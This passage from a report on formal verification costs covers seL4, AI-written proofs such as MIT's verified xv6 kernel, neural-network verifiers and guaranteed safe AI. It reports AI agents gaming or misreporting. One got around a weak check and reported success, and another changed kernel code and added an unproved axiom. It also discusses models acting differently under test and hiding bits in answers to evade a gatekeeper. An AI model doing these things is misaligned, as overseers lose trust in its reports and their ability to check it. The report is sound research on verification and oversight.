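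The MCS proof is the best evidence for this view. When Horizon Robotics joined the Foundation, it said it wanted to build a mixed-criticality platform for self-driving cars, which is the kind of use MCS serves. NIO and Li Auto were also planning vehicle software on seL4. Their membership fees may have helped start the C proof, but DARPA paid to finish it.

But a company's refusal to pay for something it can get for free is weak evidence that the thing has little value. Roads and public weather forecasts also depend permanently on public money, and few people conclude that they are useless. The comparison works well for the proofs about the kernel itself, which all users share, but less well for proofs about one company's product, which that company could reasonably pay for.

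Some of the public money is also closer to a customer's payment than to a subsidy. Like HENSOLDT Cyber, the NCSC has paid to maintain software it uses. It uses seL4 to keep parts of high-security systems separate, which had often required specially built hardware, and reports that this has saved money.

The record does show a failure in how the public money was provided. A road authority usually has a maintenance budget, whereas seL4's proofs have depended on a series of research grants, each with its own aims and end date. Work on the MCS proof stalled between funders, and CSIRO broke up a team whose skills take years to acquire. In 2022 Heiser described governments paying for research and industry paying for development. Porting a finished proof to another processor is closer to development than to research, but DARPA is paying for the 64-bit Arm version of MCS.

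## How far has AI cut the cost of such proofs?

AI systems can now write nearly all the text of a proof about an operating-system kernel, and can repair it after most changes to the code. Under the assumptions set out below, a team starting today could design and verify a kernel like seL4 in roughly 3 to 8 person-years, compared with 22.7 for the original. Most of the remaining work is designing the system, deciding what to prove, and checking that the theorems mean what people think they mean.

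### Two tests on the seL4 proofs

seL4's proofs are public, which makes them a convenient test for AI. Researchers delete a human proof, keep the theorem and ask a model for a new proof, which Isabelle then checks. Two Chinese-led teams published such tests in 2026. Their best models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough for an organisation to run the model on its own computers.

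*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, a model trained to write a whole proof in one go. Its training data contained about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with a generated explanation of what the step does. With up to 256 attempts at each theorem, the model proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). With five attempts, it proved 37%. Among theorems about the C code, it proved 13 of 46.

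He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the operating-systems conference OSDI, built a system that searches for a proof one step at a time:

1. The model reads the current proof state, meaning the goals still to prove and the facts available, and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. Simple rules repair some of the rejected ones, for example by replacing a lemma that does not exist with one that has a similar name.
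3. Other tools discard states that repeat earlier ones or that have a counterexample, since nobody can prove a false goal.
4. The system ranks the remaining states and continues from the best.
5. If the search fails, the system passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that tries to finish them with automatic provers.

The ranking uses the probability p that the model gave to each step. A state reached after L steps scores

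(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L.

Suppose one branch has a single step with probability 0.5, which scores log 0.5 = −0.69. Another has three steps with probability 0.7 each and scores log 0.7 = −0.36. The system explores the longer branch first, although the probability of all three steps is only 0.7³ = 0.34. Without dividing by the number of steps, L, it would favour short branches and seldom reach the end of a long proof.

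One of the theorems it proved concerns the relation "refers to the same object as" between two capabilities c and c′:

same_object_as c′ c = same_object_as c c′.

This is obvious in English, but it needs a proof because the definition treats different kinds of capability separately. The human proof reduces the equation to an implication in one direction and leaves the rest to a general-purpose tactic. The AI system explored seven ways of breaking up the problem before settling on a separate case for each kind of capability c′ could be. Simplification removed most of the cases, and Sledgehammer finished the others in eight short steps. The last step used a lemma, which a person had already stated and proved, that establishes the same fact for capabilities specific to one type of processor.

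He and colleagues report that their system proved 77.6% of the theorems in the FVEL benchmark, which is drawn from the seL4 proofs. But they count 2,167 theorems proved and 692 unsolved, which gives 75.8%.

The tests differed too much to show that searching step by step is better than writing whole proofs. The 660 theorems came from files that seL4's developers designate as important. Most of the FVEL theorems were a random sample from the same parts of the project as the training data, and on theorems from parts the model had never seen, the success rate was 69.8%. AutoReal-Prover was also given the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, while the other system had to find useful lemmas itself.

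The earlier record of 27.06%, which Zhang and colleagues quote, has the same problem. The Selene method achieved it with GPT-4 on 340 selected theorems, but with a related model it proved only 5.6% of the FVEL theorems. Zhang and colleagues call a direct comparison difficult.

### What the scores leave out

The score of 77.6% overstates the share of the work that AI could have done, because the theorems it proved were mostly short ones. Their human proofs make up only 36.2% of the lines in the benchmark. For theorems whose human proof exceeds ten lines, the success rate was around 20%.

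He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 71.1% of the effort of writing proofs. They gave the system the first part of each human proof and measured how much it could complete alone. The estimate treats every line as equally hard. It also excludes the work of writing theorem statements, invariants and helper lemmas, which people had already done.

Choosing the right lemmas is a large part of proving a theorem. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the lemmas and definitions used in the human proofs, the success rate on a sample of 105 theorems fell from 54% to 23%. A new project would have no human proofs to take them from.

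The models may also have been trained on seL4's proofs, which were online before training began. Both teams checked for copying. Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of the successful proofs differed from the human version, and He and colleagues found that similarity fell as proofs grew longer. These results make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still have learned from the published proofs which lemmas are useful.

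Special training may already be unnecessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a test of an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself using ordinary software tools. Whenever the proof assistant Coq rejected a proof, the agent read the error and tried again, up to thirty times. It proved every lemma it was given without expert help. The tutorial for F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, dates the change to late 2025. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the promise of AI automation for proofs has since "largely become a reality".

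### A whole kernel in 102 days

The best evidence about the cost of a complete project comes from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report using Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4 had in 2009. The project took 102 days, including building a new proof framework.

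The MIT proof goes further than seL4's in some ways. It covers eight processor cores running at once, devices that write directly to memory, and sudden power failures. The seL4 Foundation does not expect a proof for a multi-core design until 2028. The MIT proof also starts from the finished binary, so it does not depend on the compiler. But unlike seL4's confidentiality theorem, it does not show that one program cannot learn another's secrets. It also does not show that the system ever produces any output.

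The main theorem concerns what a user sees. For instance, if someone types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof had to show that the kernel and several small programs work correctly together. Along the way, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program and one in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor.

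The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs, or 190 for every line of the kernel. Heiser puts the ratio for seL4 at 19. Yet the MIT proof took far less human work, so the length of a proof no longer indicates how much work people put into it.

The two researchers typed 6,058 instructions, with a median length of 13 words. Most simply told an agent which proof to finish. The longer ones contained design decisions, because the agents were poor at inventing abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long that the proofs stalled. They could finish only after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories. The agents also needed help deciding which part of the kernel controls which data when several cores run at once.

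Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers usually had to discard the work and start again with a more precise goal, and in three cases they needed three attempts. For one hard problem they asked two other agents to criticise the plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proofs in about another two hours.

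Smaller projects report similar savings. The Lean project, which develops the proof assistant of that name, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for blockchain programs (Lean, 2026). The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

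*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost of verifying cryptographic code at a few dollars per line, based on about 5,100 theorems. That is far below seL4's $362 per line, but the newer figure appears to cover the AI and not the researchers' time. The comparison is also uneven because published standards already specify most of what cryptographic code should do.

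### Repairing proofs after a change

The MIT project also measured upkeep, which has been a recurring cost for seL4. Because the proof is about the exact binary, even a small change to the source code moves addresses and breaks many proofs. The researchers adopted a new version of xv6 26 times and could time 25 of the updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions. All 25 together took 1.8% of the project's agent time.

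Most of these repairs were mechanical. In the slowest, which took 12.2 hours, the code gained a new check, so the specification had to change too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing specifications was the slowest part of the whole project, since strengthening one specification can affect proofs in many files. Agents should therefore make it much cheaper to port seL4's proofs to a new compiler or circuit board. The saving is harder to predict for a change like the mixed-criticality version, which altered invariants throughout the kernel. But the MIT team replaced its whole model of shared memory during the 102 days, which suggests that agents can help with deep changes too.

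### Who checks the specification?

Mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A new kernel, by contrast, has no agreed statement of what to prove, and its developers may change the code next month.

Isabelle or Lean will reject a false proof whether it comes from an AI system or a person, but will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Heiser gives a simple example in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, on the microkerneldude blog. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only a list of whole numbers, as long as the original and in ascending order. A program that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the required length, satisfies it. If the specification also requires every number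 in the output to occur in the input, a program could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists.

Mistakes of this kind have survived in verified code written by agents. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software for which a tool checked 49,280 proof obligations. One program used items in the wrong order when deriving a cryptographic key, yet passed every check because nobody had specified the property it violated. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

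The MIT project had a similar failure. At one stage its theorem about surviving power cuts was worthless, because it assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. They found out only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

Another agent hit a bug it did not recognise, and got past it by changing the kernel's code and adding an unproved axiom. That kind of shortcut is easier to catch than a property people forgot to ask for, because the proof assistant can list every axiom a theorem depends on, while no software can list the missing properties.

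Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduce the problem by judging the whole system by one theorem about its visible behaviour. If an agent specifies the file-reading function too weakly, saying only that it returns some bytes, the proof for that function is easy, but nobody can then prove that the command for displaying a file prints the right text. This theorem exposes many bad specifications inside the system, but it does not expose weak specifications of properties it does not mention, such as secrecy.

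People still have to read and understand the definitions the main theorem depends on. These come to 4,627 lines, excluding the standard RISC-V model, which adds about 21,000. seL4's specification has about 4,900 lines by Heiser's count. So although agents wrote over a million lines, the part people must read is about as long as it was for seL4.

The model of the hardware needs checking too. The MIT team ran 77 tests comparing its model with one emulator and two processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies. In the most serious one, the model assumed that the disk handles requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them. The researchers had to correct the model and repair the proofs. The critical seL4 crash of July 2026 had a similar cause, because the proof's model omitted a way the cache could fail.

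Good specifications save work as well as preventing mistakes. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests AI models on fixing real software faults and proving the results correct. In that test, giving Claude Opus 4.8 a specification reduced the text it processed per fault fixed by about 25%, from 517,000 to 389,000 tokens (word fragments).

### A new budget for seL4

These results can be used to estimate roughly how far AI would reduce the 22.7 person-years. The cautious estimate assumes that AI makes building tools and writing proofs four times faster, as in Sergey's project, and saves no time on design, coding or specifications.

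The optimistic estimate uses the MIT project. If its two authors did nothing else for 102 days, they spent

2 × 102 / 365 = 0.56 person-years

on the framework, specifications and proofs together. seL4's 8,700 lines are about 1.3 times as many as xv6's. If effort grows with the square of size, the same work for seL4 would take 0.56 × 1.3² ≈ 1 person-year.

| Work | Original person-years | Cautious estimate | Optimistic estimate |
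|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel design and prototype | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 | 2.25 | Included in proofs |
| Specifications | 0.5 | 0.5 | Included in proofs |
| Proofs | 11 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Total | 22.7 | 7.7 | 3.2 |

At the team's lower rate of $139,000 per person-year, labour costs fall from about $3.1 million to between $0.4 million and $1.1 million. In the optimistic estimate, design becomes the largest item.

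The saving is smaller for a team that already has the tools. Klein and colleagues forecast that a second kernel would take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof. A fourfold reduction in proof effort would bring the total down to 3.5 person-years.

The optimistic estimate may be too low. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts in verifying system software, and they relied on existing libraries for reasoning about concurrent programs. seL4 is also faster and more general than a teaching kernel, and its developers would want the security theorems, which originally took another 4.1 person-years.

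On the other hand, both estimates may overstate the work that design requires. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that one researcher directed AI agents in building an application, a verified compiler and a simple processor design in five weeks. He was responsible for the theorem statements, designs and final decisions, but agents wrote all the hardware description code.

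The AI itself may cost more than the subscription price. The MIT team paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental. But its agents read 171.8 billion tokens from temporary storage, the cheapest way for a model to reread text. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, a company that pays by the token would spend about $86,000 on those reads alone, more than the team's time would cost at a rate of $139,000 a person-year.

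### What seL4's developers expect

Heiser has been sceptical. In 2022 he wrote on microkerneldude that the community needed to extend seL4's guarantees to full, real-world systems, and that "ML [machine learning] won't do it for us". In the later, undated post on sorting, he says he does not expect anything truly like seL4 to be "verified at significantly less cost anytime soon", because much of the proof concerns invariants of the whole kernel, so a modular design will not help.

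That post discusses modular designs and older automatic provers, not AI agents. Its argument about invariants still agrees with the MIT experience, where people had to help most with invariants and abstractions. But its cost forecast now looks too pessimistic. Heiser could reply that xv6 is not like seL4 in the relevant sense, and nobody has yet tested his claim by using agents to verify a kernel as fast and general as seL4.

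Others who work with seL4 are more optimistic. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 says in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts that AI is "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry". John Hatcliff's group at Kansas State University is building agents that write models, code and contracts for systems on seL4, and people review the design and the properties to prove at set points. None of the abstracts describes using agents to maintain the kernel's own proofs.

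The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream (*Prediction*, 2025). He argues that for most systems, proofs have until recently cost more than the bugs they would prevent. But cheaper proofs do not make software companies pay for the harm that bugs do to other people, so some proofs that are worth their cost to society will still lack a private buyer.

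## What could be proved about an AI system?

Proofs like seL4's could protect the computers that run an AI model, and could show that a program written by AI meets its specification. Researchers can prove much less about the model's own behaviour. They can sometimes prove that a small change to a picture will not alter how a network classifies it, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harmless or honest behaviour. Some researchers therefore propose checking an AI system's actions before they take effect, without proving anything about the model itself.

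### The software around the model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program, the inference code, that uses them to predict the next piece of text. To run it, a company also needs an operating system, drivers for the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and tools that let the model act as an agent.

Isolating an agent is the task closest to what seL4 already does. Suppose a company wants an agent to edit a website's code but not the customer database. seL4's integrity theorem applies to every program, so it would hold for this agent regardless of the model's output, and nobody would have to understand the model's weights.

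seL4's proofs fit AI servers badly because they cover only one processor core and assume that devices such as GPUs, which write to memory directly, never overwrite the kernel. MIT's proof of xv6 covers several cores and such devices, but xv6 is a teaching system and the proof does not cover secrecy.

The weights must be kept secret because anyone who copies them has the model. A confidentiality theorem could guarantee that no program gets information about the weights except through permitted channels. The model's answers are one such channel, so a company could send them through a small gateway program and prove that it never passes more than a fixed amount of data per day. If the weights fill 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, stealing them this way would take at least 1,000 days, unless the thief can compress them. Neither theorem would prevent an employee from stealing a disk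 that holds the weights.

Inference code has an unusually clear specification, because a network is itself a formula. The difficulty is that computers store most numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result depend on the order of additions. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the specification has to fix the order or allow a margin of error.

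In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts, Anjana Rajan, who used to lead policy on formal methods at the White House, warns that a system can be unpredictable even if every part of it matches its proof. For example, an agent with permission to send emails can send a harmful one, just as a HACMS drone would carry out a valid command to crash.

### Code that AI writes

People can write a separate specification for each program that AI writes, and some programs are much easier to specify than others. The largest results, described in the previous section, include a verified compiler that AI agents built under one researcher's direction.

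In *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2025) gives AI models' success rates on smaller tasks. The models had to write a program and a proof that it met a formal specification. They succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying existing code, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year, so the other figures are probably too low for today's models. His team is also trying to produce a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

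Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, considers full verification economically infeasible for the vast majority of software modules. He suggests that people certify a library of reusable modules that AI systems can assemble into programs. His view of the cost relies on seL4's original proof and looks dated after the xv6 project. But his library would suit verification, because proving many small parts costs much less than proving one large program.

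Tegmark wants to go further and have powerful networks write verified programs to do the work instead of them. Another talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a toy example. A network learned to add numbers, an automatic tool turned the learned algorithm into Python code, and a proof in Dafny showed that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

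In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, doubts that this will work for the tasks that matter most. He expects that ordinary programs will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People knew an algorithm for addition long before anyone trained a network to add, but nobody has written a good set of rules for recognising a pedestrian. Tegmark conjectures that people will be able to extract a larger share of the knowledge in more intelligent networks, but the toy example of addition is little evidence for that.

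### Proving that a network is robust

The usual property to prove about a network is robustness. Take a network that recognises road signs, and a picture x, which the computer stores as a list of brightness values. The network is robust at x if every picture within distance ε of x gets the same label as x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the label, and the double bars stand for the largest change to any single value. Testing cannot prove that the property holds, because even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3³⁰⁷² pictures to try.

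A verifier works with the whole set of pictures at once. A toy network with two inputs shows how. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

d = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

and answers "stop sign" if d is positive. For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2 and d is 1.5, so the answer is "stop sign". Does it stay the same for every input within ε = 0.5?

The simplest method tracks the range of each number. x₁ lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ lies between 3 and 5 and h₂ between 1 and 3. The lowest value of d then appears to be 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the proof fails. But this bound is too low, because h₁ is 3 only when x₁ is 2.5, and h₂ is 3 only when x₁ is 3.5.

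A better method keeps track of how the numbers depend on each other. Many verifiers use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as the set of points one can reach from a centre by moving a limited amount in each of several fixed directions. Write x₁ = 3 + 0.5a and x₂ = 1 + 0.5b, where a and b can be anything from −1 to 1. Then

h₁ = 4 + 0.5a + 0.5b

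h₂ = 2 + 0.5a − 0.5b

d = 1.5 + b.

So d is never below 0.5, and the label is the same for all of these infinitely many inputs. If ε is 1.2, the property is false, because the input (3, −0.2) is close enough to count and gives d = 2.8 − 3.2 − 0.5 = −0.9.

The proof was easy because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ were always positive, so taking the maximum with 0 changed nothing. When such a sum can be positive or negative, the verifier must use a looser bound or split the problem into two cases. With 30 such sums, there may be 2³⁰ cases, which is more than a billion.

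### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before. The table shows some results of the winner, α,β-CROWN. Most of the questions are about robustness, but those about aircraft are about whether a collision-avoidance system follows safety rules.

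| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
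| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change.

The transformers are more relevant to language models, which have the same basic design. Their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters, like those that researchers tested on seL4's proofs, is about 92,000 times as large as the bigger of the two. (The designers had also removed questions that a simple method could answer, so the winner's 123 out of 200 understates what verifiers can do with networks of this size.)

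Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers had filtered out most questions with counterexamples, so the test would rarely catch a tool that wrongly answered "proved". ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and even the winner received one.

A "proof" in this competition is weaker evidence than a proof in Isabelle. The tools do not have to produce anything that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Many tools also ignore rounding errors by treating the network's arithmetic as exact. These errors might matter in a network with billions of operations, but in the toy example d was at least 0.5, far more than any rounding error. Hatfield-Dodds's view that ignoring them makes the conclusions irrelevant therefore goes too far for small networks.

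AI is making verifiers easier to build. Two researchers built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code. It came close to the winner's overall score and produced proofs for 111 of the 200 transformer questions.

### Why there is no formula for harmlessness

Robustness can be defined without specifying which answer is right, because it depends only on how the network's answers compare with each other. A network that labelled every picture a stop sign would therefore be perfectly robust.

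It also relies on the assumption that a small change to a picture doesn't change its meaning. That assumption doesn't hold for text. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character, but a good medical adviser should respond to them very differently.

One possible specification of honesty is that, for every prompt, the model asserts only sentences that it represents as true. To turn this into a theorem, researchers would need to define assertion in a way that excludes fiction and jokes, and to define, in terms of the weights, what it means for a model to represent a sentence as true. Neither has an accepted definition precise enough for a proof about a large model.

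Harm depends partly on what people do with an answer. An explanation of how a lock works is useful to both locksmiths and burglars. A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the score always stays below a limit. But the theorem would apply only to the score, and the second network could mistakenly give a harmful answer a low score.

Even with a good formula, the number of prompts would be a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of just ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output may have to try all of them. To avoid this, a developer could limit how fast the model's output changes with its input, but the paper argues that this would prevent the sharp distinctions a capable model needs. It recommends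 proving properties for restricted sets of inputs, such as all prompts that follow a fixed grammar.

More can be proved about a model's answer to a single prompt. Researchers have begun to build verifiers for language models, such as *BEAVER* (2025), that put bounds on the chance that an answer breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that an answer must not contain a certain password. A verifier could explore the most probable answers first. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 95% and forbidden ones with 2%, the remaining 3% could be either, so the chance of breaking the rule is between 2% and 5%. This works only for rules that a program can check, and the result applies only to that prompt.

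### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. The paper's co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

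Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank that must never exceed 50 degrees. Let T be the temperature now, u the change that the AI system orders and w the effect of everything else. The world model says that an hour later the temperature will be

T + u + w, with w between −1 and 1.

The verifier therefore approves an order only if T + u + 1 ≤ 50. If the tank is at 45 degrees, the AI system can add 3 degrees, since the result is at most 49, but not 5, since the result could be 51. The check does not depend on how the AI system chose the number.

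Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers can miss dangerous inputs and a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They accept that long experience supports some conclusions, such as that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). It would take about three million miles to reduce that chance to 5%. The conclusion also holds only while road conditions stay the same.

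Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had argued more boldly, in *Provably safe systems*, that building AI systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They reason that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. To stop a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus, for instance, they would require safety proofs from the AI system that would design the virus, the machine that would make its DNA and the drones that would spread it.

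In a later comment on a post that defends guaranteed safe AI, Omohundro agrees with the critics that proofs about the internals of transformers are unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world. The model would have to supply a proof with every action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof, which takes little computation, before allowing the action. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a research plan from a British government agency, also relies on a gatekeeper and aims for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain.

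### Does the world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In the tank example, if strong sunlight can add 4 degrees, an approved order could take the tank from 45 degrees to 52 even though the proof contains no error.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) defends the approach, which she helped to develop, by arguing that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. Engineers could let w range from −5 to 5. The guarantee would then cover sunny days, but it would also forbid some safe orders. They could also add a monitor that switches to a simple backup controller when the real temperature leaves the predicted range. Martinez Suñe adds, in reply to another critic, that the approach does not guarantee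 a failure rate of zero.

This answer is good for a tank but becomes less convincing as the world model has to cover more. DNA synthesis is the most disputed case. Hatfield-Dodds says proving a sequence safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". For comparison, researchers in 2022 simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

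The proponents have two replies. Ammann suggests rejecting every viral sequence that might produce a protein that helps the virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and it depends on reliable predictions of how proteins interact. Omohundro says a safety board should draw up a list of approved sequences, so that the machine has to prove only that a sequence is on the list. Formal verification could easily do this, because it only requires comparing strings of letters. But the board would then judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would add nothing to that judgement.

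Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal safety specification. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that science already describes well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when discussing why it matters. This is a fair criticism of the literature as a whole, though Ammann states the limits clearly.

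She also answers the worry that a very capable AI system could hide messages in its solutions. If a scheduling problem has eight acceptable answers, the choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of hidden information. If the system must also prove that its answer is the only acceptable one, it can only give that answer or decline, which carries one bit at most. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, so engineers would often have to add rules that rule out all but one.

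It is also hard to confirm that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Anyone can compile seL4 and compare the result with the verified binary. But a customer who uses an AI system over the internet cannot see what is running on the provider's servers, so someone would need to use inspections or special hardware to confirm that the proof applies to it.

Since these exchanges, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, as the proponents predicted, but the 2026 competition supports the critics' view that direct proofs about large transformers are a long way off. Neither result is much evidence on whether people can build sound world models for important tasks. In his response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A commenter replied that it was unfair to say this less than a year after the proposal. A working gatekeeper in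 a real plant would be better evidence than either side has offered.

### Comparison with seL4

The table compares seL4 with a large language model and with a gatekeeper for a single industrial task.

| | seL4 | Large language model | Gatekeeper for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 10,000 lines of code | Billions of parameters | A small checker and a world model |
| Stability | Most code stays the same between versions | Retraining can change every weight | Changes when the plant changes |
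| Specification | About 4,900 lines | None for harmlessness or honesty | Often limits that engineers already use |
| Main assumptions | Hardware, and about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code | No agreed theorem to attach them to | The world model matches the plant |

Instability is a smaller problem for networks than it may seem, because a network verifier is automatic and a developer can run it again after retraining. Proof engineers have to repair seL4's proofs by hand or with AI agents. In the competition, the tools had 100 seconds for each transformer question. The larger difference is that seL4's theorem holds for every input to the kernel, whereas each robustness proof for an image network covers only images close to one picture.

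The share of risk that lies in the assumptions is the hardest of the four to compare, because nobody has measured it for seL4 or for AI. Mars missions give an idea of how large it can be. About half of them have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Ammann cites seL4 and HACMS to support her case, and says HACMS showed that formal methods could feasibly "eliminate all exploitable bugs". HACMS did not show this, because the final vehicles still had critical weaknesses in their communications. The ground vehicle that hit obstacles also had a bad world model, even though its designers only had to model how one vehicle brakes, which is far simpler than modelling a power grid or the effects of a virus.

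## Who funds verification for AI, and do the conditions of HACMS hold there?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and DARPA both fund work on verification for AI, and private investors have put larger sums into companies whose AI systems write proofs. Most of this money supports proofs about software. The conditions that favoured HACMS largely hold for that work, but they mostly don't hold for proofs about how an AI model behaves.

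### The main funders

| Funder and programme | Announced money | What it mainly helps to verify |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Software, including the software that runs AI models |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Software through which AI agents deal with each other |
| DARPA, expMath | Total undisclosed | Code that AI writes, indirectly |
| DARPA, AI Quantified | Total undisclosed | Model behaviour |
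| DARPA, CLARA | Up to $2 million per team | Behaviour of new kinds of AI system |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million in one round | Little; mostly tests and monitoring |
| Investors in Harmonic | About $295 million by November 2025 | Code that AI writes, indirectly |
| Investors in Axiom Math | $64 million in its first round, in 2025 | Code that AI writes, indirectly |

DARPA also pays for seL4's own proofs through PROVERS, and Germany's Cyberagentur funds related work.

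### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a plan to build a gatekeeper for AI systems. Its founders hoped to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. They planned to award the programme's largest grant, £18 million, to one non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

ARIA announced on 28 November 2025 that it had cancelled that grant, about eight weeks after the deadline for applications. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He wrote that ARIA could "now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default", so a special team to develop them was much less valuable. He thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

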